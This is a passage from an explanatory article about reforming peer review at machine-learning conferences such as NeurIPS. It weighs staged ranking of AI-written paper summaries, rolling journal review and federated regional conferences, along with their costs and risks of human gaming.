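The staged process keeps an advantage in all but one of these cases. The case with shared errors is probably the most realistic. The two NeurIPS experiments suggest that reviewers on the same committee share some errors, and summaries are likely to make this worse because all 20 readers see the same few paragraphs. If a paper's main strength is an elegant proof that doesn't fit into a summary, all 20 may underrate it, and adding more readers would not help. With shared errors, the 3–10% group gains about eight percentage points instead of more than 20.

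Part of the idea has a precedent outside machine learning. Researchers who apply for time on ALMA, a radio observatory, rank each other's proposals in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of more than 8,000 proposals in which these rankings followed the same broad trends as those of expert panels. But ALMA applicants rank the proposals themselves, whereas a conference would use a summary in place of a paper whose value may lie in details.

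### Gaming and the loss of reviews

Readers in the staged process have their own papers in the competition, so they could gain by ranking good rivals last. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, the gain would be tiny, because a typical reader would rank only about 16 of roughly 24,600 papers. Assigning papers at random also makes collusion difficult. If ten authors formed a ring, a given paper would have less than a 1% chance of being assigned to any of them.

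Overselling is a more serious risk. Authors approve their own summaries, and an exaggerated summary could take an honest paper's place in the top 300. Three reviewers might then discover the exaggeration and remove the paper, but the honest paper would already have been excluded. Arbuzov and colleagues did not simulate any gaming, and they acknowledge that their defences are untested. They also say that summaries may favour conservative work that is easy to explain and hard to dispute.

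Most rejected papers would get no written human review, which is clear even without a simulation. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 would be rejected without one, or 93% of all rejections. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, that is about 21,500 papers. Their authors would get the AI's report and, if the paper passed the first check, its average place in the sets of ten. A first-year student whose paper came seventh on average would not learn from any person what was wrong with it.

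Some authors might accept this, since many of today's reviews are careless or partly AI-written. But three reviews from strangers may be the only expert feedback available to a student without experienced colleagues. Before giving up any reviews, a conference could test the summaries by having readers rank a few hundred of them alongside normal review and checking how well the rankings predict the decisions and the flaws that reviewers find.

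### Rolling review

A journal that accepts papers all year can avoid the annual peak. The 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, at three reviews each, required almost 13,000 reviews a week during the five-week reviewing period. The same reviews spread over a year would come to about 1,250 a week. Journals can also send a revised paper back to its earlier reviewers, whereas a paper that moves from NeurIPS to ICLR starts again with new ones.

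Rolling review is well established, and NeurIPS links it to the conference through its journal track. In 2026 the track is presenting 88 papers, of which 64 come from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. The journals would have to grow enormously to take a noticeable share of the main track's papers.

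Authors have little reason to make that switch while a NeurIPS acceptance counts for more in a job application. Without a deadline, reviewers may also put off their reports, and authors who need a result by a certain date can't be sure of getting it in time.

ACL Rolling Review is a compromise, with several review cycles a year. It still had to require authors to review papers, because spreading out the deadlines did not add reviewers.

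### Federated conferences

Chen and colleagues want to separate reviewing from meetings altogether. Scientific societies would run one global reviewing platform that accepts papers throughout the year. Universities, laboratories and student groups would organise regional meetings, and researchers with accepted papers would choose where to present. Livestreamed talks and permanent online poster halls would connect the regions.

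Part of the paper's case is its estimate that flights by the 3,836 first authors at NeurIPS 2024 produced 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than two tonnes per person. Regional meetings would reduce these emissions and help people who can't get a visa. Conferences would also no longer have reason to reject good papers for lack of space.

Nobody has tried the complete model, and the proposal leaves important details open, including the size of each meeting. The text gives 500 to 1,500 people, but a table in the same paper gives 50 to 200. Replacing NeurIPS 2025, which had 26,400 registrations, would take 18 to 53 of the larger meetings or at least 132 of the smaller ones. Each would need local volunteers, many of whom already review papers.

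The three sites of NeurIPS 2026 are a step toward a federated system, but Chen and colleagues object that multi-site conferences keep the single deadline and the all-or-nothing decision. A federated system would need just as many reviews, but it could spread them over the year, as journals do. Beyond that, it would mainly improve travel and access.

Smaller meetings might also deprive some attendees of conversations they value. Jenkins and Taylor point out that the proceedings are online and that people attend to talk in hallways and at dinners. More than 10,000 people travelled to Singapore for AAAI-26. A regional meeting may make it easier to talk to someone, but a student in Nairobi who works on an unusual topic might find that the few people who understand it are all at other meetings.
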